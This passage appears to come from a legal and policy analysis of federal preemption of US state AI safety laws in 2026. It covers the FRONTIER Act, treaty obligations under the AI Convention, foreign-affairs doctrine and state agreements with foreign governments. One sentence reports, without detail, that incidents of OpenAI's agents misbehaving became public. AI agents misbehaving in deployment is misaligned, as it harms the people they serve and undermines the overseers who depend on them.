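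EPIC, a privacy group that has opposed each federal attempt at preemption since the order, was still arguing in late November that the president and agencies cannot erase state laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)). EPIC is right about the law, but an order can affect state policy. A small state may not want to risk broadband funding or a lawsuit against the federal government over a law it only partly supports.

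### The 2026 bills

Congress could settle the dispute with a statute. By the summer, the main proposals paired preemption with federal duties for developers instead of only banning state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Trump administration officials who had dismissed AI's national security risks then began to take them seriously.

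| Proposal | What it would do to state laws | Floor or ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft, June | Bar laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model, for three years | Ceiling, temporary |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Bar new duties on developers concerning disclosure, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk | Ceiling, no end date |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September | Override state AI laws, to an unknown extent | Ceiling |
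| Anthropic's draft, leaked in October | Bar state laws on frontier AI, and stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Ceiling |
| Trahan's proposal, November | Keep stricter state laws | Floor |
| SAFE AI Act, outline, November | Keep stricter state laws | Floor |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the June draft. It borrowed most of its safety duties from the three state laws, then barred the states from enforcing their own versions. A document from Trahan's office called this "federalizing" the state laws, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill itself drew no such distinction. The document's list of laws the draft would preempt included a California law requiring developers to summarise their training data.

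The June draft let states keep regulating how people use AI, but the line between developing a model and using it is not always clear. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law. States could probably still regulate how companies offer chatbots to the public, but a rule that forced a company to retrain its model might be preempted.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a revised version of the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 9 replaces the draft's general bar on state regulation of AI development with a bar on "new substantive obligations" in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks to the public or the state, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, protect children, and regulate how people and businesses use AI. They could also make rules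 for "the procurement or use of AI systems by State governments", such as requiring a benefits agency to hear appeals against AI decisions.

The change persuaded some opponents. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. But the new bill dropped the three-year limit, so although states would lose authority over fewer subjects, they would not automatically get it back.

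A court would have to decide what "new" means in Section 9. It could mean any duty that goes beyond federal law, in which case SB 53 would survive only where it matches the federal rules. It could also mean any duty that a state adopts after the bill passes, which would leave SB 53 in force. The second reading fits poorly with the words "adopt or enforce", which appear to cover existing laws.

The bar also covers companies that the federal duties leave out. Under the bill, a company must have a public safety framework and a yearly compliance audit only if it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. But "artificial intelligence developer" in section 9 means anyone who builds an AI model. A company that had spent $800 million would not need a framework or audit under federal law, and a state could not require either one.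 The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

In other respects the FRONTIER Act goes further than the state laws. A start-up that spends billions but earns only $100 million over three years would escape the main duties in SB 53 and fall under the federal ones. The largest developers would also have to let a licensed outside body judge whether their safety measures are adequate, not just whether the developers follow their own plans. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend it for up to 45 days, then for renewable periods of up to 90 days, a power that none of the three state laws gives a state official. A company that disobeyed a suspension could owe $10 million a day.

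Section 9 does not expressly stop a state from banning a dangerous model outright, since a ban is not a disclosure rule, an audit or an incident report. A developer could still argue that such a ban conflicts with the federal decision on when to suspend a model.

According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Anthropic's draft bill would have displaced the three state laws much as FRONTIER would, and would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. The federal power replacing theirs was weaker, since the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and evaluators would not have needed a licence. After safety advocates attacked the draft, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called its preemption language "not precise enough" and promised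 to revise it.

The Senate's draft was harder to assess because its negotiators had not published the text. According to a Reuters report cited in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe models. Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were running the talks.

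Two November proposals would set federal minimum standards and let states go further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in the announcement (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, praised it for leaving Utah room to set its own safeguards. Trahan's proposal that month would also keep stricter state laws, a notable change for Trahan, who had helped write both House texts with ceilings.

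### The case for one national rule

Companies generally train a model once and sell it across the country. If California requires a developer to change how it trains a model, people in the other 49 states get the changed model even though they can't vote for California's legislators. In June, Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". The federal government also has the classified knowledge of weapons needed to test models for the most dangerous abilities.

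Supporters of a national rule also complain about cost. Bondi's memorandum repeats Trump's warning that 50 different sets of rules would be especially hard on start-ups.

That warning doesn't fit the frontier laws well, because their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The three laws' requirements also don't conflict. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours meets all three deadlines, and a company could write one safety framework for every state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have already created "what is essentially a national framework". The cost argument is stronger for laws like Colorado's, which cover ordinary employers and lenders, but the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those laws in place.

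The point about voters in other states is better, but it applies mainly to laws that states have not yet passed. SB 53 makes companies publish what they do but lets them decide how to train their models. A federal law could bar states from dictating a model's design and still let them ask for an audit.

Federal expertise is a good reason for Congress to legislate, but it does not by itself justify forbidding stricter state laws. Forbidding them would be easier to justify where a state rule could undo a federal judgement, for example if a state banned a model that the Commerce Department had tested and cleared.

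### The case for state authority

States acted while Congress did not. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that state lawmakers had been a "backstop" on technology for two decades. He objected that the June draft "takes the current floor" in state law and turns it into a ceiling. If states lose their authority and the federal agency in charge then neglects its job, nobody else can step in. AI also changes faster than Congress usually acts, so a ceiling that looks adequate in 2026 could be badly out of date by 2029.

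A defender of the FRONTIER Act can answer part of this objection. The bill requires the Commerce Department to review its rules for safety frameworks every year, so the federal standard can change. It would also let state attorneys general opt in to receive some of the reports that companies file. Defenders of Anthropic's draft had no good answer because, as Hashim notes, the draft never let the department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

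States also appear to have used their freedom modestly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review of state bills up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding bills failed and that those that became law mirrored existing industry practice. CSIS sees these laws as a possible blueprint for a federal law that would preempt them. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology explains that OpenAI proposed something similar, also in June 2026, under the name "reverse federalism". On this view, states have served as laboratories, and Congress can adopt the results.

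But the record up to June may not be a good guide. Several incidents in which OpenAI's agents misbehaved became public over the summer, and Hashim wrote in October that stronger state laws were "imminent". States might use their authority much more after a disaster, when a slow Congress would be most dangerous.

How much harm preemption does depends largely on what Congress offers in exchange. The 2025 moratorium would have removed every state protection it covered and offered nothing in return. Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption made it worse than no bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept preemption only alongside a strong federal regime, and only for what that regime covers, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. That seems a sensible test. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to meeting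 it than the moratorium did, though its bar on state rules for smaller developers, whom it doesn't itself regulate, would still fail.

A federal floor, which states could exceed, might make preemption unnecessary. If Congress enacted the strong federal duties in the FRONTIER Act, most states would have little reason to add to them, and companies would get most of the uniformity they want. A state that did go further would probably be responding to something Congress had missed.

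### After the midterm elections

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate in November 2026 (News From The States' *Democrats, industry groups press for immigration changes post-midterms* (2026)) and take over in January 2027. Congress had passed none of the bills by early December. Any not passed before the new members take office will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

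The new majorities can block a federal law that would bar states from setting stricter AI rules, but they cannot on their own enact one that sets minimum standards. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each house. His administration's policy has been to reduce state regulation, so he would have little reason to sign a law that left every state free to add to it. A compromise might keep existing state laws, limit new ones for a few years, or let states regulate everything except the testing of frontier models.

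The parties are less divided on preemption than on many other subjects. Democrats including Trahan and Klobuchar worked on bills with federal ceilings that state laws could not exceed, Maloy is a Republican who wants a federal floor that states could build on, and nearly every Republican senator voted against the moratorium in 2025. The New York and Illinois laws and Colorado's replacement law are all due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a few days before the new Congress begins.

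## How preemption and international AI commitments affect each other

An international agreement on AI could override state AI laws, and a federal law that overrides state AI laws could violate an international agreement. Whether either happens depends largely on what the agreement requires and whether Congress replaces the state laws it overrides.

### Whether an international agreement would settle the dispute

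The Supremacy Clause puts treaties above state law, so a treaty could end the dispute over state AI laws despite the deadlock in Congress. To do so, it would have to cover the same subjects as those laws, have force in American courts, and forbid states to go further than it does.

A single treaty would probably affect only some state AI laws. The AI Convention is mainly about how governments use AI, so the United States could carry out all of it without affecting SB 53. A treaty on testing the most powerful models would overlap with SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts, but not with the Colorado and Texas laws on how people use AI.

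Most forms of agreement would not directly displace state law. A political pledge would not displace any, and a treaty committing governments to regulate developers would probably need an act of Congress to take effect.

The dispute would then return to Congress, where opponents of the state laws would need more votes. A preemption bill usually needs 60 senators, while a treaty needs 67 if all 100 vote. Some senators who reject a federal ceiling on state rules might accept one in a treaty that also limits China. Senators would still have to agree on what the states may do.

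Treaties also tend to set minimum standards. Article 22 of the AI Convention leaves each party free to protect people more than the convention requires. Even the 1918 act that Missouri failed to overturn in *Holland* let states protect migratory birds more strictly than the federal government did. To set a maximum, an AI treaty would need a rule that, for example, bars governments from demanding further tests of a model that a recognised national institute has passed. Companies that sell in many countries would like such a rule, and governments could write one. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, on source code, already sets a maximum of this kind, though only the federal government can enforce it against a state.

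A federal clause could leave state laws untouched even if a treaty limited further tests of AI systems. Suppose the treaty allowed a reservation like the one in Article 33 of the AI Convention. If the United States made that reservation and applied the limit only to federal tests, a court would have no treaty rule to use against a state that required its own. Other parties could object that American federalism does not require the exception, because Congress has power over companies that sell AI nationwide. A limiting clause would protect the states less for the same reason.

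### When preemption would breach a treaty

Article 1 of the Council of Europe's AI Convention requires each party to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to give effect to the convention. State laws can count as such measures, since under international law a state legislature's acts are acts of the country. The word "maintain" lets a government rely on laws it already has. A party may still repeal or replace a law as long as the remaining measures are enough to give effect to the convention.

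Preemption therefore breaches a duty like this only if it removes the laws that satisfied the duty and the remaining law is not enough to satisfy it. The AI Convention is a poor example for frontier models, so suppose instead that a treaty in force for the United States requires each party to adopt or maintain measures making developers report serious safety incidents. Congress has passed no general law of that kind, so the United States would have to rely on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which probably reach nearly all the companies such a treaty would be meant to cover.

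| What Congress passes | Effect on the state reporting laws | Does the United States still comply? |
|---|---|---|
| A floor | Stricter state rules stay in force | Yes, if it complied before |
| A ceiling, with a federal reporting duty as wide as the treaty's | Displaced | Yes, if federal officials enforce the duty |
| A ceiling, with a narrower federal duty | Displaced | No, for the developers or incidents left out |
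| A bare moratorium | Displaced | No |

The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. If it had passed and the United States had been a party to the AI Convention, it would have weakened US compliance, but only in part. The moratorium made an exception for general laws that treat AI like anything else, so a person refused benefits would have kept an ordinary right to a hearing. But it would probably have blocked a state rule requiring the agency to explain the AI system's part in the decision, and Article 14 of the convention requires that kind of information.

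The FRONTIER Act would conflict little with the AI Convention, because it leaves states free to regulate their own agencies' use of AI. It would conflict with a treaty on frontier models if that treaty covered companies too small for the federal rules. The United States would then be in breach for as long as Congress neither regulated those companies nor let the states do so.

The reservation in Article 33 would not help much here, because it assumes that the subject belongs to the states. If Congress had forbidden the states to regulate that subject, other parties could argue that it was plainly a federal matter and that the central government owed the full duty, since it could hardly leave a duty to states it had barred from carrying it out. The reservation would still protect the United States with respect to state agencies.

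Federal pressure can create the same gap without preemption. Executive Order 14365 threatens to withhold broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration dislikes. Commenting on a leaked draft in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, Bullock (2025) judged the funding provision the most likely to affect state legislation and put the money at stake at more than $21 billion. He thought smaller conservative states were more vulnerable than California or New York, which can afford to lose the money. If a state gives up its law to keep the funding, the country loses that measure just as it would through preemption. No treaty duty prevents this today, but if the United States had ratified the AI Convention with the reservation, it would have promised to encourage its states to act.

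Canada and Australia are less exposed to this kind of breach. Canada's Parliament cannot cancel the duty of Quebec's public bodies to explain their automated decisions. If Australia joined an AI treaty, its national parliament could displace many state rules, but state policies on AI are mostly internal instructions, so there is little to displace.

### What a signature requires in the meantime

The United States and Canada have signed but not ratified the AI Convention, so for now they have only the limited duty in Article 18 of the Vienna Convention not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Article 18 does not require a signatory to adopt any measure or to keep the ones it has.

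Congress could repeal a preemptive ceiling or moratorium the day before ratification, and the country would then join the AI convention in full compliance. Preemption is therefore unlike sinking a historic ship after signing a treaty to return it, which defeats the treaty because nothing the country does later can put things right. Even a ten-year ban on state AI rules, with nothing in their place, probably would not defeat the convention's aims. The convention lets each party choose its own measures, and a signatory that has never had adequate measures does not breach Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties.

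A government can also end the duty by sending a letter. In May 2002 the United States told the UN that it did not intend to join the treaty creating the International Criminal Court, which it had signed in 2000. As of October 2026 it had made no declaration about the AI Convention, so it still has this small obligation as a signatory.

### Whether foreign policy alone can displace state laws

The Supreme Court has sometimes struck down state laws for interfering with foreign affairs. If the president's wish for American leadership in AI counts as foreign policy, the administration might not need a treaty or a statute to displace state AI laws. The Court decided the three main cases on quite different grounds.

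*Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) concerned the estate of an Oregon resident whose heirs lived in East Germany. Oregon let foreigners abroad inherit only if their country gave Americans similar rights and would not confiscate the property. Judges applying such laws had been judging communist governments, and the Court held that Oregon had intruded into foreign affairs, a federal field. It did so even though no federal policy conflicted with the law and the federal government had told the Court that the law did not unduly interfere with foreign relations. The Supreme Court has not struck down another state law solely for intruding into this field.

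*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) concerned a Massachusetts law that penalised companies that did business in Burma. Congress had passed its own sanctions and let the president adjust them, and the state's tougher law took away part of the president's bargaining power.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is the most useful precedent for the administration. California required insurers doing business there to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust victims' families could find unpaid claims. President Clinton had made an agreement with Germany under which a German fund would compensate victims, and had promised to try to persuade states to leave such claims to the fund. Although the agreement did not expressly override state law, the Court struck down the California law, five to four, because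 it conflicted with the president's policy of voluntary settlement. The dissenters would have required the agreement itself to clearly override state law.

Lower courts have drawn two tests from these cases, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California set out both in full in *United States v. California* (2020). The Trump administration had sued over California's agreement with Quebec to link their carbon markets, in which companies buy and sell permits to emit greenhouse gases.

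Under the conflict test, a state law is preempted if it conflicts with an express federal foreign policy set out in a treaty, a statute or a clear executive policy. The administration argued that California was undermining the president's decision to leave the Paris climate agreement and seek a better deal. The court rejected this argument because wanting to negotiate a better deal did not yet amount to a policy.

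Under the field test, a state law is preempted even if there is no federal policy when it does not address a traditional state responsibility and has more than an incidental effect on foreign affairs. California lost on the first part because it had set up an international carbon market partly to encourage other countries to act, but it won on the second because the administration had no evidence of harm. In *Crosby*, by contrast, foreign governments had protested, Japan and the European Union had gone to the WTO, and federal officials had complained consistently. The federal government had called California's programme "complementary" to its own policies as recently as 2014.

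An AI leadership policy would have trouble meeting either test. The Department of Justice's memorandum on its AI task force quotes the official aim, to "sustain and enhance the United States' global AI dominance". This aim is express and concerns other countries, but the order pursues it by domestic means. It seeks lighter rules for American companies and makes no promise to any foreign government. If such an aim were enough, a president could displace any state tax, labour or pollution law that made American exporters less competitive.

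The administration's own conduct also suggests that its foreign policy has not displaced state AI laws. The memorandum's grounds for suing states do not mention foreign affairs, though the catch-all ground would allow the argument. According to Bullock, the strongest theories publicly proposed by November 2025 concerned commerce and communications law. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens". That request would probably have been unnecessary if the administration's foreign policy had already displaced those laws.

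State AI laws also look more like traditional state regulation than the carbon market did. SB 53 deals with public safety and requires companies to tell the state about dangers to its residents. The federal appeals court that covers California has used the field test to strike down two other California laws, but both concerned events abroad. One dealt with art looted by the Nazis and the other with insurance claims from the Armenian genocide.

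The foreign affairs argument would be much stronger if the president made an actual agreement. Suppose the United States promised Britain and China that developers who passed a joint test could release their models without further checks. A state that required its own test would then obstruct a specific promise, much as California did in *Garamendi*. A court might still side with the state, because the Supreme Court in *Medellín* treated the cases upholding the president's power to settle foreign claims as a narrow group.

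State laws aimed at particular countries are more vulnerable to preemption. Texas can defend its 2025 ban on the Chinese AI app DeepSeek on government devices as protecting its own equipment. A state's refusal to buy from any company that uses Chinese models anywhere in its business would be much closer to the Massachusetts law restricting state purchases from companies that did business with Burma, which the Supreme Court struck down in 2000.

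### What states can promise to other governments

When the federal government has not acted, a US state can pass its own law without anyone else's agreement. Making a commitment to a foreign government is harder. The US Constitution forbids states to enter into any "Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation", and its Compact Clause requires the consent of Congress for any "Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power.

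Read literally, the Compact Clause would cover every exchange of letters between a governor and a foreign minister. Since 1893 the Supreme Court has required consent only for agreements that could increase the states' power at the expense of the federal government. In later cases it looked for some typical features of a compact:

- Each side's promise depends on the other side acting.
- The agreement is limited to a region.
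- A joint body has regulatory power.
- No party can change its law or leave on its own.

Under the link between California and Quebec, each government kept its own carbon law and could change it, and the joint organisation only provided technical support. Ontario joined in January 2018 and pulled out a few months later without notice, which helped show that the agreement bound nobody. In March 2020 a federal court held that the agreement was neither a forbidden treaty nor a compact needing consent, and in July it rejected the federal government's foreign affairs claim. The federal government appealed, then dropped the case in 2021 under President Biden.

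No higher court has ruled on the California-Quebec cap-and-trade link, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether its test for agreements between states also applies to state agreements with foreign governments. Most experts believe it does, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *California's Cap-and-Trade Agreement with Quebec Surviving Constitutional Scrutiny*. Practice supports this view, since the court in the California case cited a count of more than 400 agreements between American states and Canadian provinces. *State International Agreements*, a law article comparing the two countries, finds that Congress and the executive have generally accepted such agreements despite the California lawsuit.

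California has begun to mention AI in its agreements with foreign governments. Denmark and California's *Memorandum of Understanding on the Establishment of a Framework for Strategic Cooperation* (2025) was signed in San Francisco in August 2025. The two governments plan to hold dialogues on subjects including technology governance, digital safety and cybersecurity. The United Kingdom and California's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), signed in London in February, is mostly about climate and clean energy but lists AI among the subjects for joint research. Its contact points are the British energy department and California's environmental agency, so it is not a channel for discussing dangerous models.

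Both memoranda disclaim legal force. They create no enforceable rights, neither side's commitments depend on the other's, and either side may leave. These terms directly address two of the features that courts look for in a compact. They also mean that a foreign government could not hold California to any AI commitment in either memorandum.

Partnerships between American states and foreign governments are common. According to Governor Newsom's office, California has partnerships with jurisdictions in 27 countries (*California and Denmark sign new partnership on climate, technology efforts*, 2025). These arrangements are not limited to Democratic states. Denmark has more than 30 memoranda with American federal, state and city governments, including recent ones with Oklahoma, Nevada and Texas, according to State of Green.

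California could probably go further in working with foreign governments on AI without the consent of Congress. It might agree with Britain to share incident reports or accept each other's safety evaluations, if each side kept its own law and could withdraw, as in California's carbon market link with Quebec. It would probably need consent to make a binding promise not to weaken SB 53 for five years, or to set up a joint agency with power over developers.

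Courts would still apply the foreign affairs tests to a state's AI agreement, but the evidence might be different. The federal government called the carbon market helpful for years before objecting to it, whereas the current administration has opposed state AI regulation from the start and could record its objections as soon as a state signed.

A federal ceiling on state AI rules would damage such agreements more than a lawsuit would. If Congress barred states from requiring incident reports, California would soon have no reports to share with Britain, no matter how carefully the two governments had worded their agreement.

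The preemption bills now before Congress would not stop a state from adopting the AI Convention's standards for its own offices. A state cannot join the convention, which is open only to countries and the European Union, but its legislature could copy Article 14 into state law and give claimants whom a state office refuses a right to an explanation and an appeal, enforceable in state court. Under *Murphy*, Congress would struggle to forbid this.
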